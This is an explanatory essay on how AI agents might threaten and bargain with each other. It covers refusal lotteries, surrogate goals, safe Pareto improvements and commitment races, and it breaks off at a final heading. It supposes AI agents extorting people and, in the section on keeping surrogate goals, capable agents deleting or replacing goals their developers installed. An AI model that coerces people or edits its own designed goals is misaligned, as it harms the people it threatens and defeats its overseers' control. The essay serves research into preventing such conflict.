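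A commenter on Samin's post suggested that an agent could publish statistics on how it responded to earlier threats. But Alice's agent would need to see responses to about 75 threats to tell an agent that yields 20% of the time, which it shouldn't threaten, from one that yields 30% of the time, which it should. A policy that worked well would rarely attract that many threats. Always refusing is easier to check, since yielding even once shows that the agent has broken its promise.

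### Repeated demands and changing ideas of fairness

The calculation assumes that Alice's agent carries out the threat after a refusal. If it can instead back down without penalty and try again, the rule no longer protects Bob's agent. Ten separate demands, each with a 24% chance of success, would give Alice's agent a 94% chance of being paid at least once. Bob's agent could avoid this by making one draw for the whole dispute and keeping to the result. It would also have to refuse outright whenever it thought Alice's agent was bluffing, because a bluff that carries no penalty is worth trying at any *q* above zero.

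Commenters found a similar weakness in ordinary bargaining. Suppose an agent rejects a 9:1 split about half the time but will still accept an equal split afterwards. A proposer can open with 9:1 and fall back on 5:5, for an average of 7. Samin replied that the agent could reject every early offer, explain its policy, and choose at random only after the other side's final offer. Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes have honest reasons to improve a final offer, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they thought. An agent that refused to reopen talks would miss those deals, and nobody in the discussion had a way to tell honest new offers from tactical ones.

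Repeated rejections might also persuade an agent that its idea of fairness is wrong. Suppose, after several refusals, Bob's agent decides Alice deserves 5 to keep the peace. The limit rises to 37.5%, so Alice gains almost 5 from each threat, while Bob loses about 74. A threatener could accept some early losses to bring about this change. Samin thinks children learning to play together can adjust their idea of fairness, but that an agent dealing with strangers with very different values probably shouldn't, and certainly not in a way that favours one side.

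An agent that never adjusts its idea of fairness can also lose deals. It loses few if the other agent disagrees only slightly about what is fair. When splitting $10, a responder who considers $5 fair would accept an honest offer of $4.50 about 91% of the time. But one commenter worried that real disputes involve many more issues than this, and that agents with fixed and very different ideas of fairness could end up almost as badly off as if they never gave in.

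### Is a lottery over harm to people acceptable?

Many people would object to an agent that let a random number decide whether to save Bob. The agent has the 30 that would protect him, and nothing about him or his situation explains why it paid for someone else in the same position the day before. One reader asked Samin how anyone could announce such a policy without people accusing them of "gambling with lives".

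The main argument for the lottery is that always refusing puts Bob in more danger. If Alice's agent threatens him anyway, he is certain to suffer the harm if his own agent always refuses, but suffers it only about 75% of the time under the lottery. As long as Bob's agent has the payoffs right, the lottery doesn't attract any additional responsive threateners, so someone who accepts refusal seems to have little reason to reject the lottery. It also gives everyone in Bob's position the same chance. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks Bob's agent should have paid, since it still leaves Bob much worse off than payment would.

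One reply to the reader was that an agent could be unpredictable without being truly random, as countries are about when they would use nuclear weapons. The agent could, for example, pay in the most serious quarter of cases and refuse in the rest. This would look more humane and would give Bob a reason for the decision. But Alice's agent chooses how much harm to threaten, so if it worked out the pattern, it would always threaten enough harm to get paid. The draw protects people only if it does not depend on anything the threatener can control, including the severity of the threatened harm.

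## How do surrogate goals move the harm away from people?

Under a policy of refusing, paying or drawing lots, Bob still suffers the same 100 of harm if his agent refuses and Alice's agent carries out its threat. A surrogate goal changes what Alice's agent threatens. Bob gives his agent an extra goal that he doesn't care about himself, and the agent defends it as seriously as it defends him. Alice's agent can then threaten that goal instead of Bob, and he isn't harmed if it follows through.

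Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked. Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so others can extort money from it with death threats. The agent decides to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If it cares enough, a threatener can get the same money by threatening to make the sphere. The agent may still pay, since it now thinks the sphere would be terrible. But if it refuses, the worst that can happen is that the threatener makes a useless metal ball.

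People can't easily change what they care about, although Baumann wonders whether anger at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal. Developers have more control over an AI agent's goals.

### Burning money instead of harming Bob

Oesterheld and colleagues use a surrogate that fits the running example. Bob's agent treats Alice burning her own money as if she had spent it on hurting Bob. Alice's default threat is to spend 10 to do Bob 100 of harm. Her surrogate threat is to burn 10, which Bob's agent counts as a loss of 100 even though Bob loses nothing.

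Suppose Bob's agent yields to half of all threats of either kind.

| Average result per threat | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 10 | 10 |
| Bob's loss from payments | 15 | 15 |
| Bob's loss from harm | 50 | 0 |
| Bob's total loss | 65 | 15 |

Bob's average loss falls from 65 to 15, and Alice does exactly as well as before. Carrying out the threat after a refusal now destroys 10 instead of 110.

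Bob still loses 15 in payments, because his agent yields half the time and threats are profitable against any agent that yields more than 25% of the time. An agent with a surrogate goal therefore still needs a policy on when to refuse, but the surrogate can make refusing less dangerous. If Bob's agent always refused and half of all threateners ignored its policy, he would lose 50 on average, or nothing if those threateners targeted the surrogate. However, a threatener that wants to hurt Bob for its own reasons would have no interest in the surrogate.

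Bob could also pay Alice 10 in advance to leave him alone, which would give her the same average gain and cost him less than 15. But he would need to know how often his agent would yield and how much Alice would lose by carrying out the threat. Surrogate goals don't require anyone to work this out, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as an advantage. They also point out that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to yield, don't harm the threatener.

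Alice gains 10 on average from either threat, so her agent has no particular reason to pick the harmless one. Bob's agent could give it a reason by yielding slightly less often to default threats. If it yielded to 48% of them, a default threat would bring Alice 9.2 on average, compared with 10 for a surrogate threat. But some threateners won't notice the surrogate goal, and against them Bob would lose 66.4 on average instead of 65. Alternatively, his agent could yield to a threat to burn 9 as often as it yields to the default threat. Alice would then gain 10.5 on average by switching, and Bob would be no worse off against threateners that didn't switch.

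### What the surrogate has to get right

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's ordinary work. An agent that hated all burning of money might spend Bob's funds on stopping strangers from wasting theirs. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because such spheres almost never occur, so an agent that dislikes them can usually ignore them. He thinks it would be more elegant to make the goal dormant, so that the agent would dislike the sphere only if someone made it as part of a threat. The agent would then have to tell threats from trade offers, which is often hard.

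The surrogate also has to be separate from what the principal cares about. If an agent that wanted to survive adopted the prevention of murder as its surrogate goal, a single death threat would target both goals. Even with a separate surrogate, a threatener that wanted to apply as much pressure as possible might threaten the sphere and the person together. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that gets worse as it gets bigger, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without threatening a person. Alice's agent can likewise raise the stakes by threatening to burn more money, up to what Alice owns.

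A surrogate goal deflects threats only if threateners believe the agent has it. An agent could try to fake the goal, but a threatener that saw through the pretence would go back to the real target. If the goal is genuine but threateners don't believe in it, they still threaten the real target, and the agent responds as it would have without the surrogate goal. Baumann concludes that this kind of failure leaves the principal no worse off than before.

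Surrogate goals also work less well when the threatener only partly believes in them. Suppose Alice's agent is 90% sure that Bob's agent takes surrogate threats seriously, and fears that otherwise it would never pay. A threat to burn 10 then brings Alice only 8 on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat cost threateners less, to compensate them for this risk. In this case, Bob's agent would have to respond to a threat to burn about 6. If Alice's agent were less than two-thirds sure, she would do better with the default threat even if the surrogate threat cost her nothing.

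That compensation conflicts with the last of Baumann's requirements, that the surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If Alice loses only 6 by carrying out a threat, Bob's agent can safely yield at most about 17% of the time, down from 25%. An agent that yielded 20% of the time would have deterred her default threat, but it would attract the surrogate threat and cost Bob an average of 6 per encounter in payments. If a surrogate instead makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because that is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to adopt the surrogate.

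Neutrality is hard to maintain because the expense and legal risk of carrying out each threat can differ and change over time. Killing someone is illegal, unlike making a platinum sphere, and better mining technology could make platinum cheap. Burning money avoids some of this, since Alice loses the same 10 whether she burns it or spends it on harming Bob. But if harming Bob also exposed her to fines worth 5 on average, the default threat would cost her 15 to carry out, and a neutral agent should respond only to a threat to burn 15. Baumann suggests that an agent could have a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each set of circumstances, instead of one fixed surrogate.

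With many agents, choosing surrogates becomes a coordination problem. Suppose a single leak would hurt both Bob and Carol. If Bob's agent has a surrogate goal of avoiding burnt money and Carol's has one of avoiding platinum spheres, Alice's agent can threaten both at once only with the real leak. If they share a surrogate, a threat meant for Carol may cost Bob money too. Baumann proposes matching surrogates to real goals so that people with similar goals get similar surrogates. He admits that it is unclear how agents would agree on the matching, and that some might gain by choosing a rare surrogate that fewer threats would affect.

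Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good for the principal. Bob's agent might treat Alice giving 10 to Bob's favourite hospital as a harm, so that any threat she carried out would help someone. The agent would have to be kept from obstructing ordinary donations, and Baumann describes this version as particularly brittle.

### When the threatener knows more about its own costs

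Bob's agent can only estimate which threat Alice would prefer to make. Her agent might know, for instance, that a reputation for cruelty would help her in other negotiations, and so prefer the default threat even if the surrogate looks better for her to Bob's agent. If Bob's agent knew exactly how she weighed the two threats, a tiny concession would be enough to make the surrogate her better option. Otherwise, it has to concede more to be reasonably sure that she will switch, as Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains.

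Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, quantifies this trade-off with a model in which the threatener has one private payoff for carrying out a threat against the original goal and another for the surrogate. Each payoff is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The target can make the surrogate easier to threaten, which shifts the surrogate's curve towards higher payoffs. The threatener then targets whichever goal gives it the higher payoff.

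| Average advantage given to the surrogate | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |

The last column shows how much the surrogate improves the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat, on average, counting zero when the threatener prefers the original target. The target's loss is proportional to this improvement. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the two sides split the improvement, so the target loses half of it if the threat is fully credible and less otherwise. With full credibility, the three losses are therefore about 0.28, 0.60 and 1.03.

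Even a surrogate with no average advantage deflects half the threats, but it still brings some loss, because the threatener uses it exactly when it is the more convenient target. Each further unit of concession also adds less protection than the one before. The first unit raises the share of threats deflected by 26 percentage points, while the second raises it by 16 and brings a larger loss.

The trade-off still favours a generous surrogate when the harm is severe. Suppose one unit in the model is worth 2 in the running example, and Bob faces an average loss of 50 from default threats that are carried out. A surrogate with no advantage would leave him with about 25 of that loss, and one with a two-unit advantage would leave about 4. He would lose only about 1.5 in bargaining power by making the extra concession. The concession would not be worth making if the average loss were below about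 3.5.

These figures depend on the shape of the curves, and Baumann is mainly interested in the general pattern. The model is too optimistic because it assumes that threateners fully believe in the surrogate. But it also draws the two payoffs independently, which seems pessimistic for a surrogate like burning money, since anything that made Alice short of cash would affect both threats. If the payoffs had a correlation of 0.9, an advantage of only half a unit would deflect about 87% of threats, for a bargaining loss of 0.53 in the table's units. In the original model, a slightly larger loss deflects only 50%. This supports Baumann's earlier advice to choose a surrogate whose costs rise and fall with those of the real threat.

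### An agent that never acts on its surrogate goal

Two of the requirements are hard to meet together. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. If Bob's agent has blocked hundreds of attempts to damage his business, Alice has good evidence that it cares about him, and so does her agent. But if a surrogate goal doesn't interfere with ordinary work, the agent never acts on it, so the agent's record contains no evidence that it cares about burnt money. Baumann concludes that, if behaviour is the main evidence, threateners will believe in the original goal, doubt the surrogate and threaten the original.

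The dormant version makes this worse, because the goal has no effect until a threat arrives. The agent could spend some of Bob's money on preventing waste to show it is sincere, but Bob would be paying for something he doesn't want. Small sums would also be a weak signal, since an agent that was only pretending could afford them too.

Once an agent has adopted the goal, it has an incentive to keep the goal secret, because people who don't know about the sphere can't threaten to make one. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it.

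Unlike people, AI agents may be able to solve this problem by letting others inspect them. If Alice's agent could run a faithful copy of Bob's agent, it could threaten to burn money and see how the copy responds. Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start and publish the design. Both methods require Alice's agent to trust that the copy or published design matches the agent Bob is actually using.

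### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. In economics, a Pareto improvement benefits someone and hurts nobody. "Safe" means the parties can be sure that nobody will be worse off without predicting how the bargaining would have gone. In the running example, Alice gains the same on average from either threat, however often Bob's agent yields, and Bob does better if his agent sometimes refuses.

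This is useful because people often disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) discusses two drivers in a game of Chicken who each expect the other to swerve. Neither would accept a coin toss, since each expects to win anyway. They may also claim to expect to win when they don't, because the claim helps them bargain. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement by improving every outcome that might occur.

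*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the formal theory with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have found oil in the desert between them, and each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Demand Game. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

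| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army risks invasion, so each commission does better by arming, whatever the other does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left, including a war in which each side loses 3.

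The parliaments can improve on this by giving their commissions new instructions. Each commission must choose between the two unarmed options and treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, with a payoff of −3. The commissions then face the same four pairs of payoffs as before. If they would have fought over the desert, they now both send unarmed leaders to demand it, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes give the countries what they would have had with armies.

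Suppose each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. War would break out one time in sixteen, and each country would average a payoff of 0.75. Under the new instructions, each averages 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the change helps whenever war is possible and never hurts.

The commissions must be told to treat a clash as −3. If they used the true payoffs, an unarmed demand would always beat refraining, so both would make one and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got the desert, with a payoff of 2, would be worse off. Each parliament must also tell its commission to play the new game only if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to send the army. Without this condition, one country could keep its army and invade the other.

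The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each side's payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption. When two games can be matched up in several ways, it assumes that at least one of those ways pairs the outcome that would occur in one game with the outcome that would occur in the other.

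Both assumptions are plausible in a textbook game but less so when AI agents threaten each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly, and threats usually depend on commitment. The second fails if labels affect the agents' choices. An agent trained on human writing might respond differently to "war" and "unarmed demand" even when the payoffs are identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision should count as part of the game, but then fewer pairs of games will match.

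### SPIs with one side or with payments

The Demand Game requires both countries to change their instructions, whereas Bob can adopt a surrogate goal by himself. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that SPIs can work with only one side committing. In their example, two robots work on projects and share a resource that the second robot controls. The first robot always does better by stealing, so the second guards the resource closely, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to value the remaining outcomes as it would have valued the corresponding ones with theft. The second robot can then stop guarding. The robots still disagree about which project to work on, but each owner's payoff is at least 1 higher whatever the outcome.

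Even if only the first owner can commit, an SPI may serve that owner better than committing its robot to its favourite project. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people often resist being forced into a bad deal, out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation for resisting coercion. They have no such reason to resist an SPI, because it leaves neither side worse off.

Some games have no harmless outcome to substitute for the conflict, and later work tries to create one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players choose symbolic moves, called tokens, after committing to what each combination of tokens will make them do. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash, and a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and leaves the other 1. The second driver can also concede outright, but normally wouldn't, because that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The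 drivers can agree that if the first driver's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second will concede and the first will pay 3 in compensation. They then end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both tokens are "dare", the drivers randomise between crashing and both swerving, for an average of −2 each instead of −9.

Payments of this kind made SPIs much more common in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games. If players can also sell a contract tied to the token outcome to an outside party, an SPI exists in nearly every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. These results assume that the players can enforce joint commitments, which may be the hardest part of such an agreement for two agents threatening each other.

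*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes another approach, called renegotiation. The agents keep their original programs, but if those programs are about to produce a wasteful outcome, the agents replace that outcome with one that is better for both. For example, two agents about to go to war could instead simulate the war and accept the simulated result. Whether each side would want to agree to this depends on what it expects the other to do, which is also a central issue in races to commit.

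### Why not refuse, once refusing is harmless?

Once Alice's agent has switched to burning money, yielding costs Bob 30 and refusing costs him nothing, so he would like his agent to refuse every time. The payments of 15 would stop, and he would be completely safe as long as Alice's agent kept targeting the surrogate.

But Alice's agent can anticipate this. If Bob's agent refuses all surrogate threats and still yields to half of the default ones, Alice loses 10 from a surrogate threat and gains 10 from a default threat. Her agent therefore goes back to threatening Bob, and his average loss returns to 65.

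The researcher Vojta Kovařík turned this into a general objection to surrogate goals and SPIs, and the Center on Long-Term Risk draws on his analysis in its 2026 research agenda. His example is a caravan carrying $10 of goods through bandit country. If armed bandits attack and the caravan gives in, it ends up with $3 after losses and food. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods and leaves it at −$2, so it gives in. Suppose the caravan promises to treat unarmed bandits as if they were armed. The bandits then leave their weapons at home, less gets damaged, and the caravan ends up with $4. But it would end up with $9 if it resisted unarmed bandits. A merchant who knows this will tell the next caravan to resist, which is profitable as long as fewer than half of the bandits still carry weapons, and bandits who expect this will keep their weapons.

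Nobody has to plan the change. A merchant might come to prefer tougher guards without connecting this to the arrangement, or merchants with tougher guards might earn more and expand. Once companies knew that threats against their agents were harmless, they might choose the models that gave away the least money. Threateners would have trouble detecting this, because they can't see how firm the agents would have been without surrogate goals. If some threateners still aimed at people, the firmer agents would get more people hurt.

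One reply is that the caravan's promise to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones is too weak, because the caravan can still change how it treats both. It should also promise to work out how often it would resist if all bandits carried weapons, and to keep to that rate. Bandits should leave their weapons behind only for caravans that make this fuller promise. If bandits could learn which merchants keep it, those merchants would do better than merchants whose caravans still faced armed attacks. A caravan could make the promise without the bandits' agreement, and it would be no worse off if they ignored it.

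The fuller promise is hard to keep and to check because it refers to a world without surrogate goals, where the agent's developers might have trained it quite differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's working version of the condition, called foreknowledge independence, is that an agent's demands should be the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other side wouldn't take part in the SPI. According to the agenda, some researchers consider this condition important, but the precise argument for it is still unsettled.

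Oesterheld accepts part of the objection. In a comment that the agenda quotes, he says it would be a problem if he planned to hand his affairs to an AI in 20 years and made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew it would have a surrogate goal. He thinks the problem is manageable in an isolated dispute, or when an agent changes its goals immediately and makes all its later decisions with the new ones. The order matters because an agent that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how often to yield makes that decision believing that burnt money is a disaster. Bob wouldn't believe this if he set the rate himself after his agent adopted the goal.

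Contracts offer a way to do this with people. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each side could pay its representative according to the modified payoffs. Suppose Bob pays a lawyer a fee of 2, minus 1% of his losses, and the contract counts it as a loss of 100 if Alice burns 10. Paying Alice's demand costs the lawyer 0.3, and refusing costs her 1 if Alice then burns the money. The lawyer has the same incentives as if the threat were against Bob. Even if she knows the burning is harmless and Bob asks her never to pay, her fee gives her a reason to ignore him.

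Bob can still choose his lawyer, and he now has a reason to pick an aggressive one. He could avoid suspicion by using his regular lawyer, and he might find it hard to tell how aggressive other lawyers are. A company choosing between AI agents could probably test their aggressiveness much more easily by running each one through thousands of simulated threats. The contract therefore works best if Bob has already chosen his representative, or if Alice's side can check how he chose.

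The objection also exposes a gap in the theoretical case for SPIs. Bob does better with a surrogate goal and a 50% yielding rate than with the same yielding rate alone, but this doesn't show that he should choose that policy over every other, such as a surrogate goal with a much lower yielding rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with this point.

### Would the agent keep its surrogate goal?

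In *hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky looks for ways to prevent outcomes worse than death. An AI that contains a complete description of human values also contains a description of what people would most hate. Someone could use that description to make threats, or an error that reversed the AI's goals could lead it to bring those things about. Yudkowsky's concern about adding a surrogate goal is that a capable agent would remove it.

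Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that the worst possible event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string, and an AI with reversed goals would fill the universe with paper instead of torturing anyone. But the AI might notice that nobody would ever write the string if the AI didn't care about it, which would give it a reason to build a successor without the goal. Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would happen at least occasionally anyway, so that removing the goal wouldn't prevent it. The AI would have to care little enough about the event that it didn't spend all its effort on prevention. For early systems, he prefers the deeper solution of not giving them a full description of human values at all.

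The running example shows when the agent would want to make such a change. Bob's agent expects an average loss of 65 from each surrogate threat, because it counts the burnt money as a loss of 100. If it deleted the surrogate goal, Alice's agent would go back to threatening Bob and the average loss would still be 65, so deleting a neutral surrogate gains the agent nothing. But it could replace burnt money with a new surrogate, such as the platinum sphere. By its current values, an executed threat to make a sphere would do no harm, so its average loss would fall to 15. Baumann recognises this incentive to keep replacing the surrogate. Each replacement would be harmless to Bob if threateners followed it, but after several changes they might stop believing in any surrogate and go back to threatening Bob, the one target that had stayed the same.

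Baumann suggests that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are. He doesn't know how best to arrange this, since a complete ban on changing goals would prevent the agent from correcting other mistakes. He also notes that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. If the best policy for protecting Bob is to take threats to burn money seriously, the agent can follow it while caring only about Bob.

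The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly describes surrogate goals in terms of behaviour. The agent must be as likely to yield to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat, whether or not it has come to dislike burnt money. An agent with no new desire has nothing to delete, but it also knows that refusing wouldn't hurt anyone, so Alice's agent has to trust that this knowledge won't affect its decision. Oesterheld and colleagues designed a method that hides this knowledge from a language model when it decides. One step translates the surrogate threat into the matching default threat, and a separate step chooses a response based only on the translation.

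## How can commitments on both sides escalate into conflict, and what could prevent it?

A threat and a policy of refusal each work only if the other side learns of them before making its own commitment. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit without knowing that the other has, Alice's agent carries out the threat.

| | Bob's agent has committed to refuse | Bob's agent is still free to choose |
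|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent has committed to the threat | Alice −10, Bob −100 | Alice +30, Bob −30 |
| Alice's agent is still free to choose | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Depends on who commits next |

Committing first is worth 30 to either side. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls a contest like this a commitment race. He expects such races among agents that judge every act only by its future consequences. He calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, but give in to believable threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. In everyday life it usually does, so a child might refuse to hand over his lunch money if he expects the bully to come back for more.

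Which agent is effectively first depends more on what each one knows than on when it commits. If Bob's agent commits on Monday and Alice's agent commits on Tuesday before finding out, their commitments still conflict. And if Bob's agent can predict on Monday what Alice's agent will do on Tuesday, it may give in to a commitment that Alice's agent hasn't made yet.

### Why agents commit too early

Suppose each agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has already committed. Alice gains 22 on average if her agent commits to the threat. Bob loses 20 on average if his agent commits to refusing, compared with 30 if it stays flexible and Alice's agent exploits that. Both agents therefore commit, and Bob suffers the threatened harm of 100. Each choice was sensible given the agent's estimate, but the estimates were wrong because both agents reasoned the same way.

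The race also leaves less time to think. Suppose Bob's agent has a rough rule for telling threats from lawful demands, with a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would lose Bob 100. Another day's thought would halve that chance, saving Bob 5 on average. But if there is a 20% chance that Alice's agent will commit during that day, and Bob would lose 30 if it did, waiting would lose him 6 on average, so his agent adopts the rough rule now. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both would do better by letting it grow, but each gains by stopping just before the other does.

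Kokotajlo answers the objection that costly threats are fairly rare among people by listing ways advanced AI might differ. An AI could make a drastic commitment by changing its code, and might be able to prove the commitment more easily. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against or may not care about their reputations. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it, but a program might be able to bind itself to something just as foolish.

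He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, though in 2020 he added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about. Experiments provide little evidence either way. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) points out that much of the research on AI negotiators uses offers that bind nobody until the other side accepts.

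### How agents that only want fairness can end up at war

An agent may commit to punishing bullies without wanting to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each do this after thinking briefly about game theory. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, each counts the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war.

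Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 hours of computer time to share and can't pay each other, and Bob can use at most 50 hours. Nash's solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 67 and Bob 33, because she could hope for 100 and he for only 50. If each agent adopts the standard that favours its own principal, Alice's agent asks for 67 and Bob's asks for 50. Each sees the other's request as bullying and carries out its punishment.

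Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this problem, since even people can. He answers that the race to commit first pushes them to commit before they are as wise as they will later become, and that even an AI wiser than us could make a mistake we haven't thought of.

Two agents can end up in conflict even if neither has a theory of fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and both lock in the demand during that delay.

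For example, suppose the resource is worth 100 and each AI loses 50 if they fail to agree. An AI that waits will get 50, or 40 if the other has locked in its demand. An AI that locks in will get 60, or lose 50 if the other has done the same. Locking in is better on average if the AI thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other has already done so. If both AIs think so, both lock in and each loses 50.

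Instead of committing unconditionally, an AI could promise to drop its demand if it discovers that the demand clashes with the other AI's. DiGiovanni explains that it might not do this because the other AI could demand more once it sees that the first AI will back down. An unconditional commitment therefore looks safer to each AI, but it makes conflict possible.

### Punishing the decision to refuse

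Alice's agent may also try to stop Bob from adopting a policy of refusal. Baumann warns that a strong commitment not to give in makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish it. The punishment would target something Bob really values, such as his business or his life, as would punishment for adopting a surrogate goal.

Suppose Bob expects to lose 30 to each of ten threats if his agent always pays. Switching to refusal could save him up to 300, so Alice's agent would have to threaten him with more than 300 of harm to discourage the switch. This further threat creates an earlier race, in which Bob tries to adopt the refusal policy before Alice's agent can announce the punishment, and Alice's agent tries to announce it first.

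Once Bob has switched to refusing, hurting him can't make him pay again, but it might still frighten other targets into paying. The first people to adopt a policy of refusal may therefore face the most danger.

Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before considering measures that hurt threateners, so that any punishment is aimed at the surrogate. This works only if the agent with the surrogate goal then decides whether to refuse threats. If Bob keeps that decision, threateners still have a reason to target what he values. Baumann accepts that commitments to refuse might be worthwhile despite the risk of punishment.

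### Can capable agents ignore who committed first?

Some sceptics think a well-designed agent has no reason to join a commitment race. Learning that Alice's agent has committed doesn't force Bob's to give in. If Bob's agent refuses more than 75% of the time regardless of who committed first, Alice gains nothing from being first. According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to be clever enough to avoid such races and reach agreements that waste nothing.

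*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that AIs are under no real pressure to commit quickly. It considers AIs in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. Each can finish thinking and make its own commitment before it looks at the other's. Time pressure is much harder to avoid when Alice's agent can send Bob's a message. Bob's agent can leave the message unopened, but Bob is still harmed if Alice's agent carries out its threat.

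The post also describes a way to keep a small disagreement from growing into a large conflict. Two AIs are dividing a pie, and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other down to 49%. Both are now two points short, so they destroy another point each, and so on until each has 47% and 6% of the pie has been wasted.

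The extra punishment for falling short is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70%, hoping to meet one that asked for only 30%. If the other AI asked for 51% instead, the greedy AI would still keep 49%, as much as it could have got with a smaller demand.

Under the same formula, the waste grows quickly as demands rise. If both AIs demand 50 + *d* percent and set their penalties accordingly, each ends up with 50 − 3*d* percent. The two demands for 60% would leave each AI with 20%, which is much better than a war. If both demanded 67%, they would destroy the whole pie.

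Within days of publishing the post, its author found what might be a fatal flaw. An AI could make an exception to its policy by yielding to opponents that had irreversibly committed to their threats before they knew about the exception. If agents consider this harmless because the exception couldn't have influenced those opponents, then committing before learning about it becomes a winning strategy, and the race starts again. In the running example, Bob would lose 30 instead of 100 each time his agent made such an exception, and threateners would learn to avoid reading its policy.

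A commenter on the post suggests a different defence, which is to refuse demands from agents that have made themselves unable to negotiate, like a rock with a demand written on it. Refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If many rocks turn out to be former bullies, other agents will suspect all rocks and refuse more often. The post's author thought this might better explain why the races would end fairly, but became less certain that they would. The defence depends on bullies anticipating the refusal before they commit.

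Soto doubts that greater intelligence will prevent these conflicts. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its original beliefs, and two such agents may start with different ones. Suppose Bob's agent began by believing that only 10% of threateners would ignore a policy of refusal, so it always refuses. Alice's began by believing that 80% of commercial agents would pay, so it always threatens. Both agents follow the policy their original beliefs recommend, so Bob suffers 100 of harm every time they meet.

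More thinking won't necessarily help, because an agent that changes its policy in response to what it learns about the other side is open to exploitation. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, similarly argue that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs and make incompatible demands. The sceptics would be right if agents' beliefs or ideas of fairness tended to converge, but Soto has seen no convincing argument that they will.

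### Giving both sides time to withdraw

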